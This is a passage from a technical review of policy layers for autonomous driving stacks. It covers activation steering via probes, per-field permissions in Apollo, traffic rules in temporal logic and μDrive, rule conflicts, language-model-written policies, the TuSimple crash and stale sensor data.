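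The signal for the area around the car also came late, rising clearly only in the last second before impact in simulated collisions. A car travelling at 10 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs two seconds to stop, so a policy layer that relied on this signal would react too late. The pattern was clearest in the model that copied human driving. The model trained by trial and error had too few collisions for a firm conclusion, though its signal also peaked in the last second.

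To change a prediction, Jeon and colleagues used the probe in reverse. For each square of the grid, the probe has a set of weights that describe what the activations look like when it expects a vehicle there. Adding those weights to the activations pushes the model towards that prediction:

g′ = g + αw

Here g is the set of activations for one nearby vehicle, w is the average over future time steps of the probe's weights for the chosen positions, and α sets the strength of the change. The rest of the network then runs as usual on g′, and another probe reads where the model plans to take its own car.

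The researchers used this to place a vehicle in the car's path or to correct a wrong prediction. The decoded plan changed as intended in 36 of 59 cases for the model that copied human driving, 37 of 58 for the one trained by trial and error and 40 of 64 for SMART. Success depended heavily on the manoeuvre. The model that copied human driving changed its route in 20 of 23 cases but sped up in only 4 of 15. Correcting a wrong prediction could also make the plan turn in the wrong direction, as it did in two of the failures the researchers describe for SMART.

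This is good evidence that the models use their predictions about other vehicles when they plan, but it is weak support for a policy layer that writes to activations. The method changed the plan that a probe decoded a little over 60% of the time, which is too unreliable for a safety control, and this result doesn't show that a car drove differently.

When Jeon and colleagues removed all other vehicles from a scene, which should have made driving easier, their models left the road more often and made less progress towards the goal. The researchers think the models had come to depend on the presence of other vehicles because the training data contained so much traffic. More training data reduced the problem. Even a policy layer that only edits ordinary messages could run into the same effect. If it correctly deletes a false obstacle from the input of a learned planner, the planner could drive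 worse.

Probes also tie the layer to one version of the model. A probe's weights describe the activations of a particular trained network, and retraining changes those activations even if the network's design stays the same. So the researchers trained new probes for each model and each amount of training data. A company that retrains its driving model every month would need new probes every month, and would have to test again what happens when the layer uses them to change activations.

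### Permissions for each field

Most of these methods can give a layer far more access than its policies require. Ordinary modules in driving stacks already have this problem, which Hong and colleagues call over-privilege. A module can read a field it never uses, or change a field it only needs to copy. For example, one part of Apollo's satellite positioning software receives the car's velocity but doesn't use it. It also copies the car's position into another message, and nothing prevents it from publishing a different position.

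AVGuardian presents a tool that finds such cases by static analysis, examining source code without running it. The tool follows each field along every path the program could take through a module. If no path uses an incoming field, the module doesn't need to read it. If every path copies a field unchanged into an outgoing message, the module doesn't need permission to change it.

In Apollo 5.0, the tool found that modules could read 520 fields they did not need to read, or 69% of the fields they received. They could also change 61 fields they did not need to change, or 30% of those they published. Apollo's developers told the researchers that this excess access probably arose because they had kept the message formats general and permissive to encourage outside contributions.

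If the tool removes a permission that a module needs, the module may stop working properly while the car is moving. Overlooking an unneeded permission leaves the stack no worse off than before, so Hong and colleagues designed the tool to leave a permission in place when in doubt. They found no needed permission among those it would remove, and it overlooked fewer than 1.7% of the unneeded ones. To establish which fields the modules use, they ran the modules on recorded and randomly altered messages and then inspected the remaining fields by hand, so the result depends partly on their reading of the code.

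The messaging software then enforces the permissions while the car drives. If a module does not need to read a field, the software blanks the field before the message leaves the sender, because an attacker who controls the receiving module could ignore a check made there. If a module should only copy a field, the program that first produced the value attaches a digital signature, and the messaging software at the final receiver verifies the signature. If someone has changed the value along the way, the receiver fetches the latest value from the original source, which may be slightly newer than the one it should have received.

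A valid signature doesn't prove that a value is recent, since an attacker could store a message and replay it later. The signature therefore also covers the time of publication, and the receiver rejects values older than a set limit. In the hardest test, the attacker replayed the most recent earlier value. With limits that caught 99% of these replays, the system also rejected between 0 and 5.5% of genuine values, depending on the topic, with the highest rate for the car's own position. In a more realistic attack, the replayed value had to be at least four seconds old to do damage. Genuine values arrived within 110 milliseconds, and the system made no errors.

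All this added about 8 milliseconds to the average time between a new position estimate and the resulting control command, raising it from 110 to 118 milliseconds. (The paper's introduction gives the increase as 10 milliseconds.) The worst case was 138 milliseconds. Signing took nearly 2 milliseconds per field and accounted for 72% of the added time, so the delay depends mainly on how many fields need a signature.

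In simulation, Hong and colleagues used the unneeded permissions of a single sensor driver to make the car misplace obstacles or stop detecting them, and crash. By the same reasoning, a policy layer that may write to everything is the most over-privileged module in the stack. A bug in it, or an attacker who controls it, could do whatever any other module could do. Even a simple gate can have this problem. In Autoware 1.9.1, an old version, the researchers found that the command gate had permission to change steering, acceleration, brake and gear values that it only needed to copy. A policy layer that acts on final commands would sit in the same place.

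Designers can fix this by giving the layer its own list of permissions, based on what its policies need. For the red-light policy, the layer may read the values listed at the start of this section and write only the speeds in the planned trajectory. If someone later adds a policy for swerving around obstacles, the list has to change too, and a reviewer can see that the layer is about to gain control over steering. Software outside the layer has to enforce the list, because the layer, like any other module, can't police itself. Designers who want a central module to read many values can split the layer into a large part that examines data but can't write any, and a small part that can write a few fields.

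Designers should also use the static analysis to confirm that the receiving module uses a value before they rely on changing it. Apollo's modules did not use 69% of the fields they received, so a layer could easily write to a field that has no effect on the car. The analysis takes between half an hour and six hours per module, so a team can repeat it with each release to find any fields that an update has made irrelevant.

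Permission checks can also block the layer's own corrections. Suppose the planner signs its planned speeds and the layer lowers them so that the car stops at a red light. The controller's messaging software would detect that the signature no longer matches, treat the change as tampering and fetch the original speeds from the planner. The car would then drive through the red light even though every security check worked as designed. To avoid this, the layer needs explicit permission to change those speeds and must sign the new values itself. It also needs limits on how large its changes may be and how long they may last, because the signature proves only that the layer wrote the values, not that they are safe.

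## Writing the policies and settling conflicts between them

A policy layer that is allowed to change the planned speeds also needs written rules that state exactly when to change them and to what. Traffic law is the obvious place to start, but legislators write it for human drivers, who fill in details that software needs spelled out.

### From a sentence of law to a formula

The clause on red lights in Article 38 of China's road traffic regulations begins, in English translation, "When the red light is on, vehicles are prohibited from passing." An exception lets vehicles turn right if they do not hinder anyone else. In *LawBreaker*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) turned this and many other Chinese traffic rules into formulas to test Apollo against them in a simulator.

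The formulas use signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about values that change over time. It combines ordinary comparisons, such as "speed is below 0.5", with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", which can have a time limit. For a car that is not turning right, the red-light rule becomes:

□((red ∧ d < 2 ∧ ¬right) → ◇[0,3] (v < 0.5))

Here □ means "always", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and ◇[0,3] means "at some point in the next 3 seconds". The car's speed is v, and d is the distance in metres to the stop line or the junction, whichever is nearer. Whenever the light is red and the car is within 2 metres of the line and not turning right, its speed must drop below 0.5 metres per second within 3 seconds.

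The law does not define how close to the line a car has to be, how slow counts as stopped or how long stopping may take, so the researchers chose the three numbers themselves and let users adjust them. The units also need care, because the LawBreaker paper lists speed in kilometres per hour, while the paper on REDriver, the policy layer that reuses the formula, lists it in metres per second. The difference hardly matters here, since a car moving at 0.5 in either unit has almost stopped. But a layer that read a limit of 30 km/h as 30 metres per second would let the car drive at 108 km/h.

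The formula also allows some stops that the law forbids. Suppose a car is 2 metres from the line, moving at 4 metres per second, and brakes evenly to a stop in 3 seconds. It travels 6 metres and stops 4 metres past the line, which satisfies the formula but breaks the law. A policy for a layer therefore has to specify where the car stops as well as when, for example with the earlier condition v² ≤ 2as.

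A small change to a formula can cause the opposite error. LawBreaker's original formula checks whether there is a stop line within 2 metres ahead. In REDriver, Sun and colleagues instead use the distance to the line, which in their worked example is −0.75 metres once the car has passed it. Since −0.75 is less than 2, the formula, taken literally, requires a car that entered the junction on yellow to stop inside it when the light turns red. To prevent this, the layer has to ignore the light once the car is past the line.

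The exception for right turns also makes an optional action compulsory. The law allows a car to turn right on red, but the formula requires it to start moving within 2 seconds if nobody else has priority. In a simulator test, a car that hesitates is only marked as a failure. A run-time layer that enforced the formula could make the car set off at a red light when the law lets it wait. *SafeAuto* (2025), which uses a language model to turn traffic rules into logic, instructs the model to ignore anything a driver "may" do. That avoids the false obligation, but if the resulting rules keep the ban and omit its exception, the car will never turn right on red.

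Sun and colleagues examined 60 rules for LawBreaker and could express 57 of them in a formal logic. The other three were too vague, such as a duty to obey the instructions of ferry staff. The team could test only 24 rules because the simulator lacked things like railway tracks. Apollo broke 14 of those 24. The same logic can score how close a plan comes to breaking a policy, which helps when a layer corrects trajectories.

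### μDrive: policies that change planner settings

A formula can identify a bad plan, but it does not specify what the layer should do about it. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2024), in *μDrive*, present a language whose rules include the response. They designed it mainly so that passengers could set their own driving preferences, but it can also enforce traffic law. A rule has a name and up to four other parts, as in these two illustrative rules:

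| Part | Fog rule | Road rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger: the event that starts the rule | Fog starts | The car detects a 40 km/h sign |
| Conditions: what must be true at that moment | The car is not on a motorway | None |
| Actions: the settings to change | Maximum speed 30 km/h, longer following distance | Maximum speed 40 km/h |
| Exit trigger: the event that ends the rule | Fog stops | The car leaves the road |

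If the car is not on a motorway when fog starts, μDrive activates the rule and overwrites the planner's maximum speed and following distance. It keeps the new values in place until the fog stops.

Apollo 9.0 gives outside software almost no control over these settings, so Wang and colleagues added a module that reads the rules and an interface that passes the settings to the planner. A new setting takes effect in the next planning cycle, after an average of 109 milliseconds for speed and 105 for distance. Changing lanes takes about a second, because Apollo has to calculate a new route first.

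The planner uses distance settings while it plans, so its usual checks cover the result. But the extended version of Apollo applies speed settings by adjusting the trajectory after the planner has produced it, so those checks may not cover the slower trajectory. μDrive has a separate trajectory check that a rule can switch on.

Apollo does not detect weather, so Wang and colleagues added a way to supply weather information from outside. Without it, the fog rule would never start.

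To test the μDrive language, the researchers used an updated version of LawBreaker to find situations in which Apollo broke Chinese traffic law, then replayed those situations with μDrive switched on. They ran each experiment 20 times. The interventions worked for 10 of the 16 parts of the law that they tried. The other six needed functions that the simulated car lacked, such as fog lights. In each of ten scenarios that they examined more closely, Apollo obeyed the law in fewer than half of the runs on its own and in every run with μDrive.

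This is weaker evidence for a policy layer than it looks, because some of the interventions were live human commands, such as "stop" and "launch". The researchers used these where Apollo could not recognise the situation, for example at congested junctions or when the car had to give way while turning. Three of the ten scenarios fit that description, but the paper gives no count. In those cases, a perfect score shows that the car obeys a well-timed command, but a written rule might not have triggered at the right moment. The tests also replayed known failures, so they can't show how often the rules would intervene needlessly in ordinary traffic.

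### When two rules disagree

Two μDrive rules conflict if they contain the same action with different values. A new rule that conflicts with an active one does not become active. If several rules could start at the same moment, μDrive picks them in no fixed order.

Suppose the car passes the 40 km/h sign and the road rule sets its maximum speed to 40 km/h. The car then drives into fog. The fog rule would set the maximum to 30 km/h, but it stays inactive because the road rule has already set one. The car may therefore drive at 40 km/h in fog, even though the layer contains a correct fog policy and the test scenarios treat anything above 30 km/h in fog as a violation.

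μDrive rejects the whole fog rule, so the car also loses the longer following distance, even though nothing conflicts with that part. When the car later leaves the road and the road rule ends, the fog rule still does not start, because its trigger was the fog setting in.

If the fog comes first, the 30 km/h limit stays in force and the road rule fails to start. If both triggers occur together, either limit can take effect, so the same software could pass a test on one drive and fail it on an identical one.

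The check also misses some real conflicts. Setting a minimum speed in the fast lane and setting a maximum speed in fog are different actions, so μDrive could require at least 60 km/h and at most 30 km/h at the same time.

A live command has priority over any rule and deactivates every active rule that conflicts with it. A passenger who asks for 40 km/h while the fog rule is active therefore also switches off the following distance set by that rule. That may suit a system for personal preferences, but a passenger's command should not deactivate a policy meant to enforce a safety limit.

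### Settings left in force

Exit triggers are optional in μDrive. Without one, the fog rule would keep the car at 30 km/h after the fog had cleared, until someone cancelled the rule or gave a conflicting command.

A rule with no exit trigger can also let the car drive too fast. Wang and colleagues describe a cautious driver whose rule sets a maximum of 45 km/h at every 50 km/h sign and has no exit trigger. They write that the setting lasts until a later rule overrides it. Under their formal definition, however, a later rule that sets a different maximum conflicts with the active one and cannot start, so the 45 km/h limit stays even if the car enters a 30 km/h zone. Anyone who builds on the language would have to check which description the code follows.

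A rule with an exit trigger can still stay active too long if the layer misses the event. For example, the "fog stops" message never arrives if the weather service drops out just as the fog clears, and a camera may fail to see the end of a roadworks zone. A safer design checks at every cycle whether the fog is still there, instead of waiting for one message. It also gives each setting an expiry time and specifies what happens if data is missing. For fog, the layer could keep the lower limit for a minute or two and then alert an operator.

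The layer also needs a way to determine which value to restore when a rule ends. μDrive's formal definition removes a finished rule from the active list but includes no step that restores the old setting, although the paper's examples assume that driving returns to normal. The layer should work out the setting afresh from the rules that still apply, because a value saved when the rule started may be out of date. For example, the saved value will be wrong if the speed limit changes while a fog rule is active.

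### Other ways to settle a conflict

Designers could instead rank the policies, always take the stricter value, or reject a conflicting set of policies before the drive. The outcomes below are inferred from how each method works, not measured in driving tests.

| Method | Fog maximum 30, road maximum 40 | Fog maximum 30, fast-lane minimum 60 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First active rule stands (μDrive) | 30 or 40, depending on which rule started first | Both apply, which is impossible to obey |
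| Fixed priorities | 30 if fog ranks higher, otherwise 40 | The higher-ranked rule applies |
| Stricter value | 30 | No answer, because the two rules pull in opposite directions |
| Rejection before the drive | The author has to combine the rules | The author has to choose, for example by making the car leave the fast lane in fog |

**Fixed priorities** make the outcome predictable, because the order of events no longer matters. *DriveMCP* (2026), a driver-assistance design, ranks legal compliance first and then lets safety and grip lower the recommended speed further. When uncertainty is high, it defaults to the most conservative safe action. But it is hard to find one ranking that is right everywhere. If the law always comes first, a car may wait for hours behind a broken-down lorry because the only way past crosses a solid line. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous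 Driving*, argue that future systems need more flexibility, since a safety-critical situation may justify briefly breaking a rule.

Taking the **stricter value** works for speed limits, because the lower limit satisfies both rules. It does not help with a choice between stopping and clearing a junction. If a fog rule stays active because its exit trigger was forgotten, its 30 km/h limit overrides every higher limit for the rest of the drive, so this method depends on expiry times.

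**Rejecting conflicting rules before the drive** gives a person time to resolve the conflict. Software can search for pairs of rules that could be active together and give one setting two different values. *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (Gaaloul, Ghazal and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver, a program that determines whether any combination of values can satisfy a set of conditions, to look for situations that one rule would pass and another would fail. A solver can find only contradictions that follow from the conditions it is given, so it would miss the fast-lane conflict unless someone had also stated that the minimum speed can't exceed the maximum.

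*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework Combining Inductive and Deductive Reasoning for Autonomous Driving Planning* (2026) describes a system that checks rules for conflicts while the car is driving. A language model writes three to six rules for the current frame. If they contradict each other, the software sends them back with the error messages until the model produces a consistent set. The model may not finish in time for the car to act, which is a strong reason to settle conflicts beforehand.

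A designer can combine the methods by checking the policies for conflicts in advance, using the lower limit when two policies set different maximum speeds, and ranking policies by priority only for the conflicts that remain.

### When language models write the policies

Writing and checking all these rules by hand is slow, so several groups have tried language models. *FixDrive* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4 Turbo to write μDrive rules after Apollo has broken a law, crashed or got stuck. It searches the record of the drive for the moment of the failure and an earlier moment when it was becoming likely. The model receives a picture of each moment, the text of the law, the weather and Apollo's default settings. A fixed output format ensures that its answer is a valid μDrive program. The process takes less than 15 minutes and costs about $0.08 per failure.

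A program can be valid and still fail to solve the problem. In eight scenarios with 20 attempts each, 82 of the 160 programs solved the problem. With written descriptions instead of pictures, only 29 did. FixDrive's reported 100% compliance applies to the programs that had already worked in simulation, so simulation testing is an essential part of the method.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses the same eight scenarios. AgentSpec is a rule language for AI agents in general, including agents that write code or control robots. Its rules have a trigger, a check and an enforcement action, but no exit trigger. It applies every rule that becomes active, so if two rules set the same value, the result may depend on which one runs last. Rules translated by hand from FixDrive prevented all eight failures. OpenAI's o1 wrote six rules without seeing examples of the failures, and these prevented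 five.

| What Apollo did wrong | GPT-4 Turbo programs that worked (FixDrive) | o1's rules worked (AgentSpec) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failed to give way on green and crashed | 6 of 20 | Yes |
| Turned left at a stop sign and hit oncoming traffic | 10 of 20 | Yes |
| Entered a junction on yellow | 9 of 20 | No |
| Entered a junction on red | 20 of 20 | No |
| Stopped behind an obstacle in the fast lane | 4 of 20 | Yes |
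| Drove faster than 30 km/h in fog or rain | 20 of 20 | No |
| Approached a congested junction | 10 of 20 | Yes |
| Got stuck behind a stationary vehicle | 3 of 20 | Yes |

o1 failed three scenarios, including the two that GPT-4 Turbo always solved. The models had different information and wrote in different languages, so the table can't show which is better, but it does show that success with one set-up is a poor predictor of success with another.

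Both models are now old, and current ones would probably fail less often, but their mistakes are still instructive. For bad weather, o1 wrote a 30 km/h limit that applied only in the fast lane. To prevent collisions, it wrote a rule that stops the car suddenly whenever an obstacle is within five metres. This rule counted as a success in the experiment because it prevented the crashes. On a city street, where parked cars are often that close, it could cause repeated false interventions.

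Testing policies in ordinary traffic can reveal such problems. Sun and colleagues applied all 22 of FixDrive's distinct programs to 269 standard Apollo scenarios. The car completed 253 of them, compared with 244 without the programs, and had eight accidents instead of nine. These tests are better evidence than replays of the original failures, though they are still simulations.

It also shows that a flawed rule can pass testing. One of the published programs changes the following distance and several other settings when a vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead, but it has no exit trigger, so by μDrive's formal definition the new settings stay for the rest of the drive. This did no visible harm in the 269 scenarios, perhaps because the settings mostly make the car keep its distance.

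Newer studies suggest that better models still need these checks. Gaaloul and colleagues asked eight model variants, including versions of GPT-5, to correct a rule that predicts whether a simulated car will stay in its lane. The original rule was wrong about 27 of 198 recorded runs, and every corrected version matched all 198. Experts then reviewed the individual conditions in the new rules. They judged only 20% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's conditions valid, although they gave its explanation full marks. A typical fault was an invented upper bound, such as "between 0 and 8" in place of "greater than 0", which can fit every recorded run and still be wrong about new ones.

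Choosing the right law for a situation is also difficult. Jian and colleagues asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to list what Chinese law requires and forbids in 896 combinations of road features. They scored how much its wording overlapped with answers people had prepared, with 1 as a perfect match. The model alone scored 0.23 for required actions and 0.15 for forbidden ones. When software first matched the situation to the relevant laws using a structured catalogue of road features, the scores rose to 0.73 and 0.77. At a competition for 20 self-driving systems, the researchers also ran a monitor based on this method in real cars with simulated traffic. It found that 85% of the systems crossed lane markings illegally, and experts confirmed the violations it reported. These results support using the method to monitor driving, but not yet to intervene in it.

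A second model can review the code that a first model writes. In *Driving, Fast or Slow?* (2026), one model turns traffic regulations into code and another judges whether the code matches the text. They repeat this until the code compiles and the second model approves it. This should catch careless mistakes, but both models can misunderstand a law in the same way. Designers can also limit the damage a bad policy can do. In *MILD* (2026), a system that advises human drivers, any model output that contains a direct throttle, brake or steering command is invalid.

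Someone still has to check the numbers. In *Commit2Drive* (2026), explicit rules limit the manoeuvres that a driving model may choose. The first version let the car keep its speed when the stop line of a red light was 8 metres ahead. A reviewer rejected that decision, and the developers added a rule about how far ahead a red light matters. At 30 km/h, a car covers 8 metres in about a second, and to stop within that distance it must brake hard, at more than 4 metres per second squared.

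## Keeping values current and consistent

Even a policy with the right numbers can trigger at the wrong moment if the values it checks no longer match what is happening on the road. Four faults can cause this, and they need different defences. The examples in the table all involve one car following another.

| Fault | Example | Main defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An old value | The layer uses a gap that the sensors measured half a second ago | Timestamps and expiry times |
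| Values from different moments | The layer compares the car's present position with the other car's earlier position | One snapshot per decision, with all values adjusted to the same time |
| A value that changes between the check and its use | The layer approves one trajectory, but the controller follows a newer one | Passing on the checked copy, and checking versions before writing |
| An edit that leaves dependent values unchanged | The layer lowers the car's braking limit, but the planner keeps a following distance based on the old limit | Recomputing everything that depends on the edited value |

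### The TuSimple crash

On 6 April 2022, a truck with TuSimple's self-driving technology was travelling at 65 mph on Interstate 10 in Tucson, Arizona, with a safety driver and an engineer on board. When they tried to switch on the self-driving system, the truck veered left, crossed another lane and hit a concrete barrier. Nobody was hurt.

The truck reportedly carried out a left-turn command from two and a half minutes earlier. According to an internal company report described in The Wall Street Journal's *Self-Driving Truck Accident Draws Attention to Safety at TuSimple* (2022), someone in the cab had not properly rebooted the system before engaging it, and the system had not erased the old command as it should have. At 65 mph, the truck would have travelled about 4.4 kilometres in those two and a half minutes, so the command was meant for a place far behind it.

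TuSimple blamed human error. In a statement published by The Drive, it said that two operators had re-engaged the autonomous mode without completing all the necessary steps. In a report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, the company added that nobody had initialised the computer unit, and that the uninitialised control unit then turned the steering to the left. *The TuSimple crash raises safety culture questions* (2022), a critical blog post, reproduces that report. The company's account doesn't mention the old command but is compatible with it, because a control unit that starts without clearing its memory can act on whatever is still there. The figure of two and a half minutes comes only from the internal report.

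Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University told The Wall Street Journal that the self-driving system had turned the wheel and that it was misleading to blame the whole accident on human error. They said common safeguards would have prevented it: the system should refuse to engage when it isn't working properly, ignore commands even a couple of hundredths of a second old, and never turn so sharply at 65 mph. The researchers have the stronger case. The operators did make a mistake, but it led to a sharp turn only because the software had kept an old command and carried it out.

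According to Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Looks into TuSimple Accident* (2022), TuSimple grounded its fleet, launched an independent review and added automatic checks. The company told NHTSA that the system could no longer engage unless it was fully functional. That restriction would have prevented this crash, but a fully functional system could still carry out an old command if nothing checks its age. The federal trucking regulator later closed its investigation without penalties, according to a company announcement reported by Elkins for Investing.com.

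A policy layer could fail in the same way if it stored an override before a human driver took over, then applied it when the system came back on. No policy layer played a part in the crash itself.

### How old the values are in practice

Values in a working stack can be older than a policy's author expects. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (He and Shi, 2025) reports an average of 522 milliseconds from perception to decision on a full-size vehicle running Autoware. A car at 40 mph travels more than 9 metres in that time. Passing messages through ROS 2 took 369 of the 522 milliseconds. Replacing the messages on the most urgent paths with shared memory cut the average to 290 milliseconds.

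*ADPerf* (Pham, Costa and colleagues, 2025) measured obstacle detection alone, which took 116 milliseconds on average in Apollo and 128 in Autoware. New lidar scans arrived during that time, and the software dropped 52.7% of them in Apollo and 6.8% in Autoware. The Apollo figure is probably too high for normal use, because the test recordings contained 20 scans a second, twice Apollo's default rate. But even at the default rate, a scan arrives every 100 milliseconds, too fast for a detector that needs 116 milliseconds per scan.

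Detection also slowed down as the number of obstacles rose, by about 0.8 milliseconds per obstacle in Apollo. The data is therefore oldest in dense traffic, where a policy about other cars matters most. In one simulation, Autoware changed lanes and reached its destination in 30 seconds. Pham and colleagues then added four vehicles beside its route, and the share of scans that took more than 100 milliseconds rose from 13.8% to 23%. The car stopped and never changed lanes, although it could have done so safely. Because of the dropped scans, the tracking software lost track of some vehicles and treated them as new when they reappeared. Without their history, their predicted paths were poor, so the planner kept restarting.

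*Fixed-Priority and EDF Schedules for ROS2 Graphs on Uniprocessor* (2025) reports much better results from a simulated benchmark, in which the path from lidar to collision estimate always took less than 100 milliseconds with standard software and less than 25 with better scheduling. The benchmark imitates the connections between Autoware's programs and covers only part of the route to a driving decision, so designers shouldn't use its figures to set time limits for a real car.

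A guaranteed upper limit on data age would be more useful than an average, but *Work-in-Progress* (2025), a study of scheduling in Autoware, explains why the usual methods can't calculate one for it. They assume that each input comes from a single publisher and that a program uses the oldest waiting message first. But many of Autoware's programs combine several inputs, take all waiting messages at once or select messages by timestamp. For now, a team has to measure data age in its own vehicle and pay attention to the slowest cases.

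Delays of this size can make driving much worse. *SWIFT* (2026) tested its learned driving model in the CARLA simulator with different delays between observation and command. The model's driving score fell from 75.6 with a delay of 100 milliseconds to 50.2 with 500 and 11.3 with 1,000. A longer delay also made the model decide less often, so the test doesn't separate the effect of old data from the effect of fewer decisions.

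### What old data costs in distance

A formula for the safe following distance shows how much an old value matters. It comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues published in 2017. Hoffmann, Fröhlich and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Protected*, use it in a run-time checker:

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b₁ − v₂² / 2b₂

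Here v₁ is the speed of the car behind and v₂ the speed of the car in front. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at b₂. The car behind takes time ρ to respond and, in the worst case, accelerates at a during that time. It then brakes at b₁, the least braking that the rules require of it. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before braking, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

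Suppose both cars drive at 20 metres per second, the response time is 0.5 seconds and the acceleration is 2 metres per second squared. The car behind brakes at 4 metres per second squared and the car in front at 8. The safe gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres.

If the data is 0.1 seconds older, the car reacts 0.1 seconds later, so the extra age counts as extra response time.

| Change | Response time (s) | Own braking (m/s²) | Safe gap (m) |
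| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.5 | 4 | 40.4 |
| Data 0.1 s older | 0.6 | 4 | 43.5 |
| Weaker brakes | 0.5 | 3 | 58.8 |
| Both | 0.6 | 3 | 62.3 |

The extra tenth of a second adds 3.2 metres to the required gap. The car travels about 2 metres in that time, and the rest is needed because the car is assumed to accelerate, so it is going slightly faster when it starts to brake. Using an outdated braking limit of 4 m/s² when the true limit is 3 m/s² makes the gap 18.4 metres too short, the same error as ignoring almost 0.6 seconds of extra data age.

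The 522-millisecond delay that He and Shi measured in Autoware would use up the whole half-second response time before the brakes began to act. If that delay were the entire response time, cutting it to 290 milliseconds would shorten the safe gap from 41.1 to 33.8 metres.

### Timestamps, clocks and expiry times

To work out how old a value is, the layer needs the time at which the sensor took the measurement. The sensor drivers on He and Shi's vehicle stamped each message just before publishing it. The lidar delivered ten scans a second, so if one scan takes the full 100 milliseconds, the timestamp is about 100 milliseconds too late for the scan's first points. Later modules can add to this error. If Autoware's obstacle detector stamped its results with the time it finished, they would seem another 128 milliseconds newer. Modules should therefore pass on the original sensor time, and a value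 calculated from several measurements should carry the time of the oldest.

Some messages arrive without a timestamp. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026), a study of roadside units that check messages from vehicles, records the timestamp as missing rather than filling in the current time, which would make the data appear new. A policy layer can do the same and treat a value of unknown age as expired.

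Calculating an age also requires the sender's clock to agree with the layer's. If the sender's clock is 80 milliseconds ahead, a value that is 130 milliseconds old appears to be only 50 milliseconds old. A negative age reveals a clock error, but only when the error is larger than the true age. Computers can synchronise their clocks over the car's network, but the layer still has to monitor the remaining difference and add it to every age. On a single computer, software should use a clock that only runs forwards, because the ordinary system clock can jump when corrected.

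Sequence counters don't depend on clocks. The sender numbers its messages, so the receiver can detect missing, repeated or out-of-order ones. He and Shi's shared-memory system combines frame numbers with a "heartbeat", a regular signal that the sending program is still running. Neither proves that the content is new, because a camera driver stuck on one image could keep sending it with rising frame numbers and a normal heartbeat.

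Once the layer knows a value's age, it can compare that age with a limit. The right limit depends on the use. A stop line's position can stay valid for months, while a pedestrian's is of little use after a second. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore let each piece of software set its own limit for each input. Their RSS check runs every 100 milliseconds and accepts data up to 100 milliseconds old. If age is measured from the lidar scan, Autoware's average obstacle list would already be too old for this check when it arrived. Designers of a layer for such a stack would have to speed up the stack, or accept older data and have the car keep a longer distance from obstacles.

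They also have to specify whether they mean the age of the command or of the sensor data behind it. Critics of TuSimple wanted the truck to ignore commands more than a couple of hundredths of a second old. Autoware's controller sends a command about every 30 milliseconds, so with a limit of 20 milliseconds, each command would expire before the next one arrived. The sensor data is hundreds of milliseconds older than the command. A layer can apply separate limits to the command and the data.

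*Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes TILDE, which tracks the freshness of each ROS 2 message and detects missed deadlines while the system runs. Instead of a fixed expiry time, *DAVOS* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes a confidence value that falls gradually as data gets older or sensors drift out of step. It uses long-term averages so that one late message doesn't cause a reaction. A policy layer would still need a hard limit, because an average can hide a single very old command.

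The layer needs a safe action to take when a value expires. In *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026), general-purpose AI models drove a real Toyota Corolla around cones in a car park. Each reply from the car's software includes a timestamp and the age of the camera image, and the car brakes when a command expires. In an earlier version, the models supplied paths, and a single 400-millisecond delay was enough to make a path expire. Repeated delays of that length left the controller without a valid plan for 2.7% of its cycles. Braking is reasonable at the car's top speed of 3.5 metres per second, but on a motorway it could cause a crash. The time-outs in Apollo's Guardian module, which a later section covers, raise the same problem.

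The layer's own inputs can also go out of date. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists stale information as one way a monitor can fail, and recommends specifying in advance how the monitor should behave when it fails. A policy check therefore needs three possible results: obeyed, broken and unknown. If the software treats "unknown" as "obeyed", the policy stops protecting anyone whenever the data is late, but if it treats "unknown" as "broken", every delay triggers an intervention.

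### Values from different moments

Two values can each be recent enough and still give a wrong result together if they were measured at different times. Suppose a self-driving car is following another car, both at 20 metres per second, with exactly the safe gap of 40.4 metres. The layer has its own car's current position, but its position for the car in front is 128 milliseconds old. The car in front has since moved 2.6 metres, so the layer calculates a gap of 37.8 metres and intervenes unnecessarily. If its own car's position is the old one instead, the layer calculates 43.0 metres and could miss a real violation.

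If both positions are 128 milliseconds old, the errors cancel as long as the speeds are equal. Replacing one old value with a newer one can therefore make the result worse.

At the start of each decision, the layer usually takes a snapshot by copying every value it needs, along with the timestamps, and uses only those copies until it has decided. This prevents a value from changing halfway through the calculation. But the copied values may have been measured at different times, so the layer also has to adjust them to a common time. For example, it can move the estimated position of the car in front forwards by the car's speed multiplied by the age of the data.

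The adjustment works only over short periods. If the car in front starts braking at 8 metres per second squared just after the measurement, then after 128 milliseconds its estimated position is wrong by 7 centimetres and its estimated speed by 1 metre per second. After half a second, the errors are 1 metre and 4 metres per second. Once a value's age passes some limit, the layer should treat it as expired.

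Large values such as camera images can also change while the layer is copying them, leaving it with part of one image and part of the next. He and Shi avoid this with two memory areas per sensor. The sending program fills the area that isn't in use, then switches readers to it in one indivisible step. A reader that stalls while copying could still get a mixture, because the program reuses the first area one frame later. The reader should therefore discard its copy if a new frame has appeared since it started copying. The method protects each sensor's data separately, so it doesn't ensure that a camera image and a lidar scan come from the same moment. It also assumes that only one program writes to each stream, so a policy layer should publish its corrections separately instead of writing them into another module's stream.

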